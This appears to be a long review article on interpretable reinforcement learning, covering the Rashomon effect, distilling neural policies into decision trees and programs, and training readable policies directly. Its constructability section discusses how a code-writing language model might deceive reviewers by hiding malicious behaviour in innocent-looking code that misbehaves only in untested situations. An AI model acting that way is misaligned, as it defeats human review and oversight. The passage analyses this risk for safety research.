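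Suppose the borrower at 45% lost a job and defaulted, and the one at 55% had a windfall and repaid. The best cut-off now makes one mistake, so the tolerance allows two. Every cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75 qualifies, and the ratio rises to 0.5. These chance events make the best model less accurate, but more models are now nearly as good as the best one. In their 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues argue that noise in the outcomes often has this effect, and that it helps explain why simple models do so well on loans, crime and medicine.

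The main existence result of Semenova and colleagues compares a complex class $\mathcal F_2$ with a simpler class $\mathcal F_1$ inside it, under two conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set of $\mathcal F_2$ must have a simple model from $\mathcal F_1$ within a small distance δ, and the loss must be smooth, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the model. If we pack the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit, each ball contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of its centre. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

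A second result can be illustrated with 100,000 complex models, of which 1%, or 1,000, are accurate. If the simple class consists of 526 of these models picked at random, the chance that none of them is accurate is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so a simple accurate model almost certainly exists. If only 0.1% of the complex models are accurate, that chance rises to 59%, and the simple class would need 5,156 models to bring it back down to 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random choice is artificial. Readable models might all lie in a part of the class where no model is accurate, which is why the main result needs the condition about distance.

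That condition is hard to meet if "simple" has to mean readable. In the theory, a simple class only has to be smaller or less flexible. Semenova and colleagues list known results on how well one kind of function can approximate another. One result covers functions made of $N$ constant pieces, which is what a decision tree computes. When these approximate a broad class of smooth functions of $d$ inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving that error takes four times as many pieces with two inputs, but 4,096 times as many with the 12 numbers that describe Pong. This is only a general guarantee, and a particular function may need far fewer pieces, as the very short policies for Pong suggest.

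Most of the conditions are also hard to check on real data. As a rule of thumb, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several very different learning algorithms. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

### From predictions to policies

This theory concerns prediction from a fixed set of data, in which one mistake has no effect on the next case, but a policy's mistakes affect everything that follows. A small tree that agrees with a good policy on 99% of steps will still differ from it about ten times in 1,000 steps, and one difference can lose the point or lead to positions the tree handles badly. A researcher could define a policy's loss as the return it fails to collect, but this loss may not be smooth, because two almost identical policies can get very different returns.

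The argument from noise also applies poorly to games. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on luck, but an Atari game follows fixed rules with little or no randomness. Rudin and colleagues (2024) note that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcomes without noise. For the same reason, they expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when imitating a model that has already been chosen. Distillation, which trains a tree or program to copy a network, would face this trade-off.

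On the other hand, games have moments when the choice of action matters little, which prediction problems often lack. While the ball in Pong is moving away from the agent's paddle, almost any movement will do, so many policies are equally good. A simple policy could be among them even without noise, but the number of equally good policies will differ from game to game.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, extended the Rashomon effect to policies. They trained 100 neural networks, each from a different random start, to imitate an optimal policy for a small game in which a taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, which works out every situation a policy can reach and how likely it is, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. But the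 networks relied on their inputs to different degrees. The flag for the end of the game was the most important input, followed by the fuel level for some networks and the taxi's horizontal position for others.

The differences mattered when the task changed. Gross and colleagues tested five of the identical networks on seven jobs instead of five. One network always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time, and two never finished. This supports part of Rudin's case, because no test on the original task could have distinguished these policies.

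Gross and colleagues' work doesn't show that a simple policy exists. They define the Rashomon set differently, as policies with identical behaviour but different internals, and all of their policies are networks. They didn't test whether a small tree could also complete the five jobs. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) list a more general question among the field's open problems, which is whether every decision problem with a readable description of the state has a readable solution. They think the lack of definitions is an even bigger obstacle, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a given tree is easier to understand than a given program.

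Rudin's argument should apply best to medicine, where the inputs are named measurements, the outcomes are noisy and the stakes are high, much as in her original examples. The 2021 survey also mentions a method that computes a policy only where clinicians treat similar patients differently, which leaves far fewer states to cover.

### Constructability

Another reason to want readable systems is safety. Some people who work on AI safety worry that very capable AI systems will pursue goals that nobody intended, and that people won't notice in time if they can't see how the systems work. *From Deep Learning to Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes using language models to write AI systems as ordinary code, an approach it also calls "AI safety via pull request". To correct a mistake, a language model would propose a change to particular lines of code, known as a pull request, and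 people would review the change before accepting it.

Segerie and Gédéon expect this to make systems easier to control. Reviewers could see a program's goals and test each part separately. If a program for ranking job applicants marked women down, they could delete the rule responsible without retraining anything, and the version history would show who added it and why. They would also remove dangerous skills before release, and the finished system would not add new ones to itself. Segerie and Gédéon want a collection of narrow systems, such as one that washes dishes and one that walks the dog, because they consider a fully autonomous general system dangerous even if people can read it.

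They expect readers to think that this "just won't work". Their main counterexample is the chess program Stockfish. Between its first and tenth versions, before it used a neural network, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that gap, the later version should take about 99% of the points against the earlier one. So a program can become much better without becoming longer. But chess is unusually well suited to search, and Stockfish became stronger still when its developers added a neural network in 2020.

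Segerie and Gédéon concede that no program had mastered Go, or reliably recognized everyday objects in photographs, without deep learning. They reply that human programmers are slow, and that language models may soon supply far more labour than people ever could. They estimate that about 100 million lines of code would be needed, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. This allows ten lines for each of the 10 million or so concepts that someone would know after learning a new one every minute for 20 years. Ten lines are probably too few for a concept like what a dog looks like.

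The crux for Segerie and Gédéon is what they call "non-connectionism scalability", the question of whether general, human-like ability requires a densely connected network or could come from separate, readable parts. They think Sutton's Bitter Lesson doesn't settle this, since their approach would also rely on computation and search.

For their own prototype, a cautious first step, they split the task of recognizing a type of flower into parts and trained a tiny network for each. The petal and disc detectors were about 90% accurate, and another network combined their outputs into a flower-head detector that was 85% accurate. They could swap in a different petal detector without retraining the rest, as a modular system should allow. On a test where guessing would score 50%, the full system scored 76% and a single small network scored 92%. They also needed people to sort the image segments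 by hand, because the language models they tried were too unreliable. The modular version therefore lost a good deal of accuracy on an easy task, and its parts were still networks. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, and experiments in which language models write whole policies test the idea better.

The safety argument has its own difficulty, because the language model that writes the code is itself opaque and people can't simply trust it. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the model to a laboratory and release only code that passes an audit. They admit that this requires an international agreement, and that laboratories would be tempted to use the powerful model directly.

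They also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the model won't skilfully deceive its reviewers, which is probably the weakest point in the plan. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and a good entry could pass for an honest mistake. To be safe against a deceptive author, reviewers would have to catch nearly every bug. Segerie and Gédéon recommend very thorough testing and point to the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. Such testing makes ordinary bugs rare, but a deceptive author could write code that misbehaves only in situations the tests don't cover.

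### Developing interpretable methods first

Constructability is one version of a broader call to develop interpretable AI before opaque systems grow much stronger. It is a case of *differential technological development*, the idea that people should speed up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Supporters often start with the example of a short sorting algorithm, whose code a programmer can read to see why it works. They expect that a much larger program built from small parts that people understand could be understood in the same way, so nobody would have to work out what a trained network had learned.

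One objection is that replacing opaque policies would take too long, because interpretable methods are far behind language models and might need many years to catch up. Supporters answer that governments or companies could agree to slow the development of opaque systems, or that deep learning could stall, and in either case the world would need an alternative. Deep learning shows no sign of stalling, so this reply now depends mostly on such an agreement.

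Critics also point out that a readable system can still be dangerous. If people learn to build powerful AI as ordinary code, someone could write a version with harmful goals, and an AI system might be able to improve its own source code more easily than a network's weights. Supporters reply that someone could give a powerful AI harmful goals however it is built. They add that engineers could study self-modification in weak systems first, and that it would be easier to build controls into code they understand than into a network.

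A more basic objection is that a capable system needs countless facts, such as "tyres are usually black". People would never finish writing them all down, and a learning algorithm that collected them might produce a huge tangle of learned associations. Segerie and Gédéon would have language models write the facts down, which would spare people the labour. But critics doubt that anyone could understand the result, and some argue that a symbolic system of that size would be no clearer than a neural network.

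## Copying a trained network into a tree or a program

A compromise between the two cases made so far is to use deep reinforcement learning to find good behaviour, then copy that behaviour into a tree or program and deploy only the copy. Its supporters accept that networks are good at finding behaviour but don't think a network has to carry it out. The approach is popular. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that imitate an opaque policy with a readable one, half of them using decision trees.

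The argument for copying is that a small tree may be able to represent a good policy even if no algorithm would find that tree from reward alone. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds on earlier work suggesting that networks beat simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. Its results for balancing a pole on a cart fit this idea. A three-node tree copied from a network scored the maximum 200 points, while a tree trained from reward reached only 104 after 200,000 attempts.

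### Why plain imitation fails

The simplest way to copy a network (the *teacher*) is to let it play, record each state and the action it chose, and fit a tree to the record. In Pong, a good teacher keeps its paddle close to the ball's path, so the record contains almost no states in which the paddle is far from it. Once the tree makes a mistake, its paddle may be somewhere the teacher's never was. The tree has no examples from there, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further away.

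Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much damage this can do. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the kinds of state the teacher visits, and an episode lasts T steps. If each error were isolated, the copy would average about Tε errors per episode. In the worst case, the first error leads to unfamiliar states where every later action is also wrong, and the expected number of errors can grow in proportion to T²ε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the copy would average 0.1 errors per episode in the first case and about 48 in the worst case.

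More recordings of the teacher don't help much, because they mostly show the same situations. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart by imitating a human player, on a track the kart could fall off. Extra laps by the human didn't reduce the number of falls. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against obstacles because no example showed how to get away from one.

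### DAgger

The remedy from Ross and colleagues is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects examples in the states that the copy itself reaches:

1. Let the teacher play, and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a copy to all the examples so far.
3. Let the copy play, and record the states it reaches.
4. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those states, and add these examples to the rest.
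5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever copy performed best.

When the copy gets stuck against an obstacle, step 4 adds an example of how the teacher would get out. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behavioural cloning (plain imitation) with a loop of interactive data collection added. The loop is tedious for a human teacher, who has to say what they would have done in thousands of situations they didn't choose. Labelling states takes almost no effort when the teacher is a trained network, so DAgger is well suited to distillation.

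With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. Mario travelled about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 units per stage, and did slightly better when the teacher took some of the actions in the early rounds. Without the teacher's actions, much of the early data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

DAgger also guarantees that the best copy's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about uTε. Here ε is now the error rate in the states met during training, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover quickly, u is small and errors no longer compound. But if one wrong action can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, as when the pole falls, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

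### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, which can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that has its largest reward down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The best policy goes left and turns into the passage. A policy that always goes left disagrees with it only at the passage but gets no reward, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly as much reward as the best policy.

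If the teacher was trained by Q-learning, its Q-values contain the information needed to avoid this. If the teacher would take action $a^*$ and the copy takes action $a$, the mistake costs

$$Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$$

With exact Q-values for the teacher, adding up this cost over the states the copy visits gives exactly the return it loses compared with the teacher. Bastani and colleagues build their algorithm, VIPER, around a simpler quantity, the gap between the best and worst actions:

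$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This gives one weight per state, so it works with unmodified CART, a standard algorithm for fitting decision trees.

Two states from Pong, with invented but plausible Q-values, illustrate how much the weight can vary. In the first, the ball has just left the agent's paddle and is moving away. Moving up is worth 0.51, staying still 0.52 and moving down 0.50, so the weight is 0.02. In the second, the ball is about to reach the agent's edge of the screen, a little above the paddle. Moving up is worth 0.70, staying still −0.30 and moving down −0.90, so the weight is 1.60, or 80 times as much.

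Suppose the data contain 900 states like the first and 10 like the second. A small tree fitted to the raw data would minimize its error by using its few tests on the 900 states, where the choice of action hardly matters. VIPER instead draws a new training set, selecting each state with probability proportional to its weight. The total weights are 900 × 0.02 = 18 and 10 × 1.60 = 16, so the decisive states go from about 1% of the data to 47%, and mistakes on them add much more to the tree's training error.

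The rest of VIPER follows DAgger. In each round, the current tree plays and the teacher labels the states the tree reaches. The algorithm adds these labeled states to the data, resamples by weight, and fits a new tree from scratch. At the end, it returns the best tree from all rounds. If the teacher outputs action probabilities rather than Q-values, as PPO does, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead.

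The weight is a rough measure, though, because a state gets a high weight if just one of its actions is disastrous, even when the other actions are equally good and the tree would never pick the bad one.

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a DQN that won every game 21–0. The network worked from the screen, while the tree received a few numbers for the position and motion of the ball and the agent's own paddle. Over 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER found a tree that also won every game 21–0. Much smaller trees did nearly as well, and DAgger needed far larger ones for the same scores:

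| Score in Pong | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree of 769 nodes is too large for a person to take in as a whole, but it is small for a computer to check mathematically, which was the main goal of Bastani and colleagues. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, 31 nodes were enough for perfect play. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run, the tree scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189 but had 9,757 nodes. Some of these nodes may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

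### Searching for a program that behaves like the network

A program can be much shorter than a tree if its language has the right building blocks. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, developed neurally directed program search (NDPS) and tested it mainly on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

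Their language has numbers, arithmetic, if-then-else and two operations on a sensor's history. `peek` returns one reading, such as the latest or the one before it, and `fold` combines several, for example by adding up the last five. Even this small language allows far too many programs to search, so a person also supplies a *sketch*, which restricts the program's structure. For TORCS, the sketch allows only programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula for keeping a quantity near a target. It adds three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing.

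The search starts by recording a lap driven by the trained network. It lists short programs that fit the sketch, with blanks for the constants, and fills in the blanks so that each program's outputs are close to the network's. It then tries these programs on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward. Each later round has four steps:

1. The current program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken at every point. As in DAgger, this gives examples from wherever the program has ended up.
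2. The algorithm generates similar programs by removing parts of the current one and regrowing them within the sketch, trying shorter versions first.
3. It fits the constants of each candidate by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier guesses to decide which values to try next.
4. It keeps the candidate whose actions are closest to the network's.

The search stops when the reward no longer improves. In step 4, it measures how closely a program matches the network rather than the program's reward, because a tiny change to a program can change the reward abruptly, for example by making the car hit a wall.

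NDPS found this program for acceleration on a track called Aalborg, rewritten here in a more familiar notation:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - rpm)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The track position is 0 on the centre line, and `rpm` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program switches between two controllers that differ only in their target, which is higher when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. If the engine speed is steady at 0.42, the output is about +0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 off it, so the car speeds up when centred and eases off otherwise. The last term reduces acceleration when the engine speed is rising. The program uses just two of the 29 sensors, and someone who knows PID control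 can follow all of it.

The program was easier to read than the network, but slower. On the easier of two tracks, its lap time was 61.6 seconds, compared with 54.3 for the network. On the harder one, Aalborg, it took 2 minutes 39 seconds, 45% longer than the network. However, the program steered more smoothly and finished laps on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed.

Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the sketch, or without the examples from the program's own laps, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program for the easier track that took over two minutes a lap, and none for Aalborg. But without if-then-else, lap times were almost the same on the easier track and only 6 seconds longer on Aalborg. So most of the program's performance came from the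 PID formula that people had put in the sketch.

NDPS scored 183 out of 200 on the cart-pole task, below the 195 that counts as solving it. The search probably caused the shortfall, because a very simple rule, VIPER's three-node tree, is enough for essentially the same task.

### When the program can't express what the teacher does

A network can brake and steer in response to subtle combinations of sensor readings that a short program can't reproduce. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) use the established term *representation gap* for a program's inability to express its teacher's policy. Closer imitation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the network takes a bend at full speed with a precisely timed turn, a program that copies the speed but slightly mistimes the turn will crash. Taking the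 bend slowly would be safe and may be the best style available to a program, but an imitator has no examples of it to copy.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the teacher close to what a program can express. Their algorithm, PROPEL, begins with a program π, such as a simple controller written by hand, and improves it in two alternating steps. In the first, it adds a neural network $f$ as a correction:

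$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

Deep reinforcement learning trains $f$ to increase the reward of the combined policy $h$ while the program stays fixed. A small λ keeps $h$ close to the program. In the second step, PROPEL looks for a new program that imitates $h$, using DAgger with either an NDPS-style search or a tree-fitting algorithm. The new program replaces π, and the two steps repeat. Each new program needs only a modest change from the previous one. Verma and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that the errors from these conversions don't build up from round to round.

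They tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks, with 25 training runs on each. The neural policy came from DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, or "crash" if more than half of the runs produced a policy that couldn't finish a lap.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
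| Hand-written controller | 312.9 | 322.6 | 244.2 | 340.3 | 402.9 |
| DDPG network | 78.8 | 89.7 | 101.1 | crash | crash |
| Program copied by NDPS | 108.3 | 126.8 | 163.3 | crash | crash |
| Tree copied by VIPER | 83.6 | 87.5 | 110.6 | crash | crash |
| Program from PROPEL | 93.7 | 119.2 | 147.3 | 124.6 | 256.6 |
| Tree from PROPEL | 78.3 | 79.4 | 109.8 | 118.8 | 236.0 |

The results help explain why early programmatic policies lost performance, a question Rudin and colleagues raised. PROPEL's program was faster than NDPS's on every track, so part of the loss came from imitating a fixed teacher. PROPEL's program was still much slower than the network on the three tracks that DDPG could handle. The trees came much closer to the network's performance and sometimes exceeded it, perhaps because a tree can grow to fit more detail than a short program.

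PROPEL also had the advantage of starting from a hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed. This reliability seems to have been important, since PROPEL failed on several tracks too when it started from a DDPG network instead. A simpler method in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) keeps the teacher fixed and improves the program through small changes. On a pendulum swing-up task, its programs did almost as well as their teachers, so on easy problems the gap between program and teacher can be small even without PROPEL's extra step.

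### From trees to editable programs

VIPER's trees can be larger than necessary because each node tests a single number. To play Pong, a policy has to know whether the ball is above the paddle, which depends on the difference between two heights. A tree with single-number tests must approximate this comparison with a series of paired tests, such as whether the ball is above 40 and the paddle below 40, then whether the ball is above 50 and the paddle below 50, and so on.

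Kohler and colleagues, whose Pong program appeared earlier, avoid the staircase by also giving the tree-fitting algorithm the difference between every pair of inputs. These *oblique* tests are easy to read, since `Player.y - Ball.y` is a vertical distance. The number of possible tests grows with the square of the number of inputs, so their method, INTERPRETER, first removes any input that never changes, such as the position of a fixed ladder. In the submarine game Seaquest, this cuts the inputs from 172 to 54. INTERPRETER then runs ten rounds of DAgger or of VIPER's weighted version and picks the best tree. It rewrites each node as an if-else statement in Python and merges branches that lead to the same action. Converting the tree to Python doesn't change the policy, but it lets people edit the result as ordinary code.

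With at most 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat their PPO teachers in six of eight Atari games. Trees whose tests each used a single number fell far short of the teachers, even with many nodes. Extraction took a few minutes on an ordinary processor. Unlike Bastani and colleagues, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of a given size did about equally well without VIPER's weighting. They suggest that the oblique tests may be responsible, or that the weighting needs better Q-value estimates than their PPO teachers could supply.

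Tennis was one of the failures. It resembles Pong, but the player moves in two dimensions and changes ends. A 64-node program couldn't match the network, so Kohler and colleagues split the task by hand. They extracted one 32-node program for each end of the court and added a rule to choose between them. The combination beat the 64-node program, which suggests that the tree-fitting algorithm failed to find a useful structure that people could see. The programs also failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

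### Pruning

Another approach is to start with a large tree and cut it down. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used the INTERPRETER method to produce trees with up to 1,024 leaves (the end points, where the tree gives an action) and compared three ways of pruning them. The first limits the tree's depth, and the second removes splits in parts of the tree where nearly all the examples have the same action. Neither method takes into account how well the policy performs.

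The third method counts how often the policy visits each node during play and tries removing the least-used ones. A rarely visited node can still be crucial, such as one that handles the moment in Pong when the ball is about to pass the paddle, so the method replays the task after each cut. It rejects the cut if the score falls too far below the previous score or drops below a fixed minimum. To save time, it tests nodes in batches, and if a batch fails, it tries each half separately. This method did best in most tasks.

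In a task where the agent lands a spacecraft, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the average score fell from 237 to 206. The network scored about 262. A tree with 126 leaves scored only 164, less than the 32-leaf tree. The standard deviations were 90 to 150 points, so some of the difference between tree sizes may be chance. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by counting leaves and didn't ask people to read the trees.

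Pruning can't restore what the first copy missed. Even with 1,024 leaves, the half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 to its teacher's 8,898, and the tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 to 3,917. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably the cause. But Kohler and colleagues reported that much smaller programs matched the network on the half-cheetah, which is hard to reconcile with the tree's result. A copy can also do better than its teacher. In another version of the landing task, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, possibly because the simpler policy left out some of the network's flawed behavior.

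### The network has to come first

Copying still requires training a deep network, with all the experience and computation that takes, and the copy tends to inherit the network's faults. On the Ruudskogen track, 68% of DDPG's training runs produced a policy that crashed, and 68% of the copies made by NDPS and VIPER crashed too. Seaquest gives no points for bringing rescued divers to the surface, so the network in the INTERPRETER experiments didn't learn to do it, and neither did the program that copied it.

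Supporters reply that the network is a tool for finding the policy and can be deleted once the copy works. Since only the copy is deployed, nobody needs to understand the network's weights. A fault that survives the copying is at least in a form that people can read and change.

The teacher also doesn't have to be a network, because DAgger needs only something that can supply a good action in any state. Bastani and colleagues used a classical control method as the teacher to get a cart-pole policy with a stability guarantee, and obtained another perfect three-node tree. Kohler and colleagues copied a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, and the resulting program chose the same amount of fertilizer every time. For most of the games and robots in this section, however, the only good teacher available was a network.

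The reply is convincing where the copy performs about as well as the teacher, as in Pong. For the walking robot, the tree scored about half as much as the network and was far too large to read, so the robot's owner would have good reason to deploy the network instead.

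## Learning an interpretable policy directly from reward

Some researchers don't use a trained network. They start with a random tree, rule list or program and improve it using the reward it receives. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, compared with 34 that imitate an opaque one. The count of 54 is a little high, because it includes 20 methods for splitting a task into sub-tasks, eight of which don't focus on interpretability.

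The main argument for training a tree on its own return, rather than to copy a network, is that the tree that agrees most often with the network doesn't always have the highest return. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimizing trees for decision problems, makes this argument. Direct training would also avoid the need to train a teacher network and the faults that a copy inherits from it.

### A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient

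Gradient descent improves a network by calculating how the result would change if each weight changed slightly. In a decision tree, a slight change to a threshold nearly always leaves the result the same. Suppose the gap is 5 in the Pong tree's test `gap > 4`. The test is true, and it would still be true with a threshold of 3.9 or 4.1, so the derivative with respect to the threshold is 0. At a threshold of exactly 5, the result flips and the derivative doesn't exist. In neither case can the algorithm use the derivative to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. It also can't gradually change which input a test uses, because there is nothing halfway between testing the ball's height and testing the paddle's.

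The obvious remedy is to soften the test with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\text{gap}-4)}}$$

Here α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1 and a gap of 5, μ is about 0.73, so the tree weights the "yes" branch at 73% and the "no" branch at 27%. Lowering the threshold to 3.9 raises μ to 0.75, and gradient descent can use this gradual change to adjust the threshold. But a soft tree no longer sends each state down a single path, so a reader has to add up the contributions of all its leaves to find out what it will do. Before people can use the tree, somebody has to make the splits crisp again, which can ruin the policy.

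### Differentiable trees

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) trained soft trees of this kind with PPO. Each node compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. After training, they made each node crisp by keeping only the input with the largest weight, rescaling the threshold to match and replacing the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test. They also kept only the preferred action at each leaf.

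Pong shows what can go wrong. Suppose a soft node has learned to test whether

$$1.0 \times \text{ball height} - 0.9 \times \text{paddle height} > 4$$

This roughly tests whether the ball is above the paddle, which is the right thing to test. The crisp version ignores the paddle and tests only whether the ball's height is above 4, which is almost always true.

Silva and colleagues chose PPO over Q-learning after studying a corridor of four cells with rewards in the middle two. The best policy moves right from cell 2 and left from cell 3, so the tree's one threshold should settle at 2.5. With Q-learning, the threshold could settle at five points, only one of them correct. With a policy-gradient method (PPO is one), it could settle only at about 2.47. This is one small example, but it suggests that Q-learning, the learning rule behind DQN, may work poorly with soft trees.

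They tested the trees on balancing a pole, sending drones after wildfires, landing a spacecraft and a small battle in the game StarCraft II. They also trained soft rule lists. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Inputs | Network | Soft tree | Crisp tree | Soft rule list | Crisp rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| Wildfire tracking | 6 | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
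| Lunar lander | 8 | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| StarCraft battle | 37 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

The soft trees matched or beat the network everywhere, so gradient descent can train a tree-shaped policy. The crisp versions kept nearly all of this performance in wildfire tracking but lost it in the landing task, and the StarCraft rule list went from the best score to almost nothing. Silva and colleagues emphasize that their crisp trees did up to seven times better than an ordinary decision tree. That tree was a weak opponent, though, because they had fitted it to a record of a trained policy's actions without DAgger's extra rounds. (A small user study in the same paper found the crisp trees and lists easier to use than a simplified network.)

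### Keeping the splits hard during training

One way to avoid soft splits is to give the agent extra actions that test its inputs, such as checking whether one is above some value, so that its best policy amounts to a decision tree. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) object that this makes the learning problem harder and limits the method to very simple tasks. Their method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary tree with PPO and keeps its splits hard throughout.

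Each node in SYMPOL stores a score and a threshold for every input. When the agent acts, the node uses only the input with the highest score, computes the sigmoid and rounds the result to 0 or 1. In the example above, 0.73 becomes 1, and the tree follows only the "yes" branch. When the algorithm computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the sigmoid. It handles the choice of input in the same way. This method, the *straight-through* estimator, gives only an approximate gradient, because the gradient belongs to a slightly different function, but the rewards during training come from the same tree that people read afterwards.

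A hard tree is also less stable to train than a network, because changing the split at the top can send most states down a different path. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on, ending with 128 times the initial amount, and increase the batch size at the same rate. Performance fell when they removed these measures.

They compared SYMPOL with a network, a tree copied from that network by a version of DAgger, and a soft tree before and after making it crisp. Each method trained for a million steps, with five runs per task:

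| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Copied tree (depth 8) | Soft tree | Soft tree made crisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | −77 | −205 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −124 | −221 |

The last column shows how much a soft tree can lose. SYMPOL avoids that loss, and its trees averaged only about 50 nodes after redundant tests were removed, compared with 292 for the copied trees. Training took under 30 seconds, about as long as training a network. Marton and colleagues also tried VIPER, which scored 480 out of 500 on cart-pole. They point out that its earlier perfect score came from an easier version of the task, which lasts 200 steps instead of 500.

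On the landing task, however, SYMPOL scored almost 300 points below the network. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree, copied from a network, had 32 leaves and scored 206 on a similar task, while SYMPOL's trees had about 28 leaves. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests in Ringer and Tokic's tree could compare two inputs. Still, it suggests that a readable tree can land the craft and that direct training failed to find one.

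SYMPOL did better in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees what is in the cells around it. It scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on all five tasks, close to the network on four of them. On the fifth, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the network 0.76. Questions such as "is there lava in front?" have yes-or-no answers, so hard splits are no disadvantage. In one of these worlds, the tree also showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava but not to look for the goal. The agent got stuck when Marton and colleagues moved the goal.

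SYMPOL has no teacher, but it uses a neural network during training. PPO needs a *critic*, which estimates the return from each state, to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. Marton and colleagues use a full-sized network for the critic and discard it after training. The critic never outputs actions, so the tree doesn't have to imitate anything.

### Logical rules trained like a network

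"And" and "or" are as abrupt as a threshold, so logical rules have the same problem with gradients. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, deal with it by building a network whose units slowly turn into logical operations. Each input $x_i$ is 1 for true or −1 for false, and a unit computes

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \delta\,\big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big)$$

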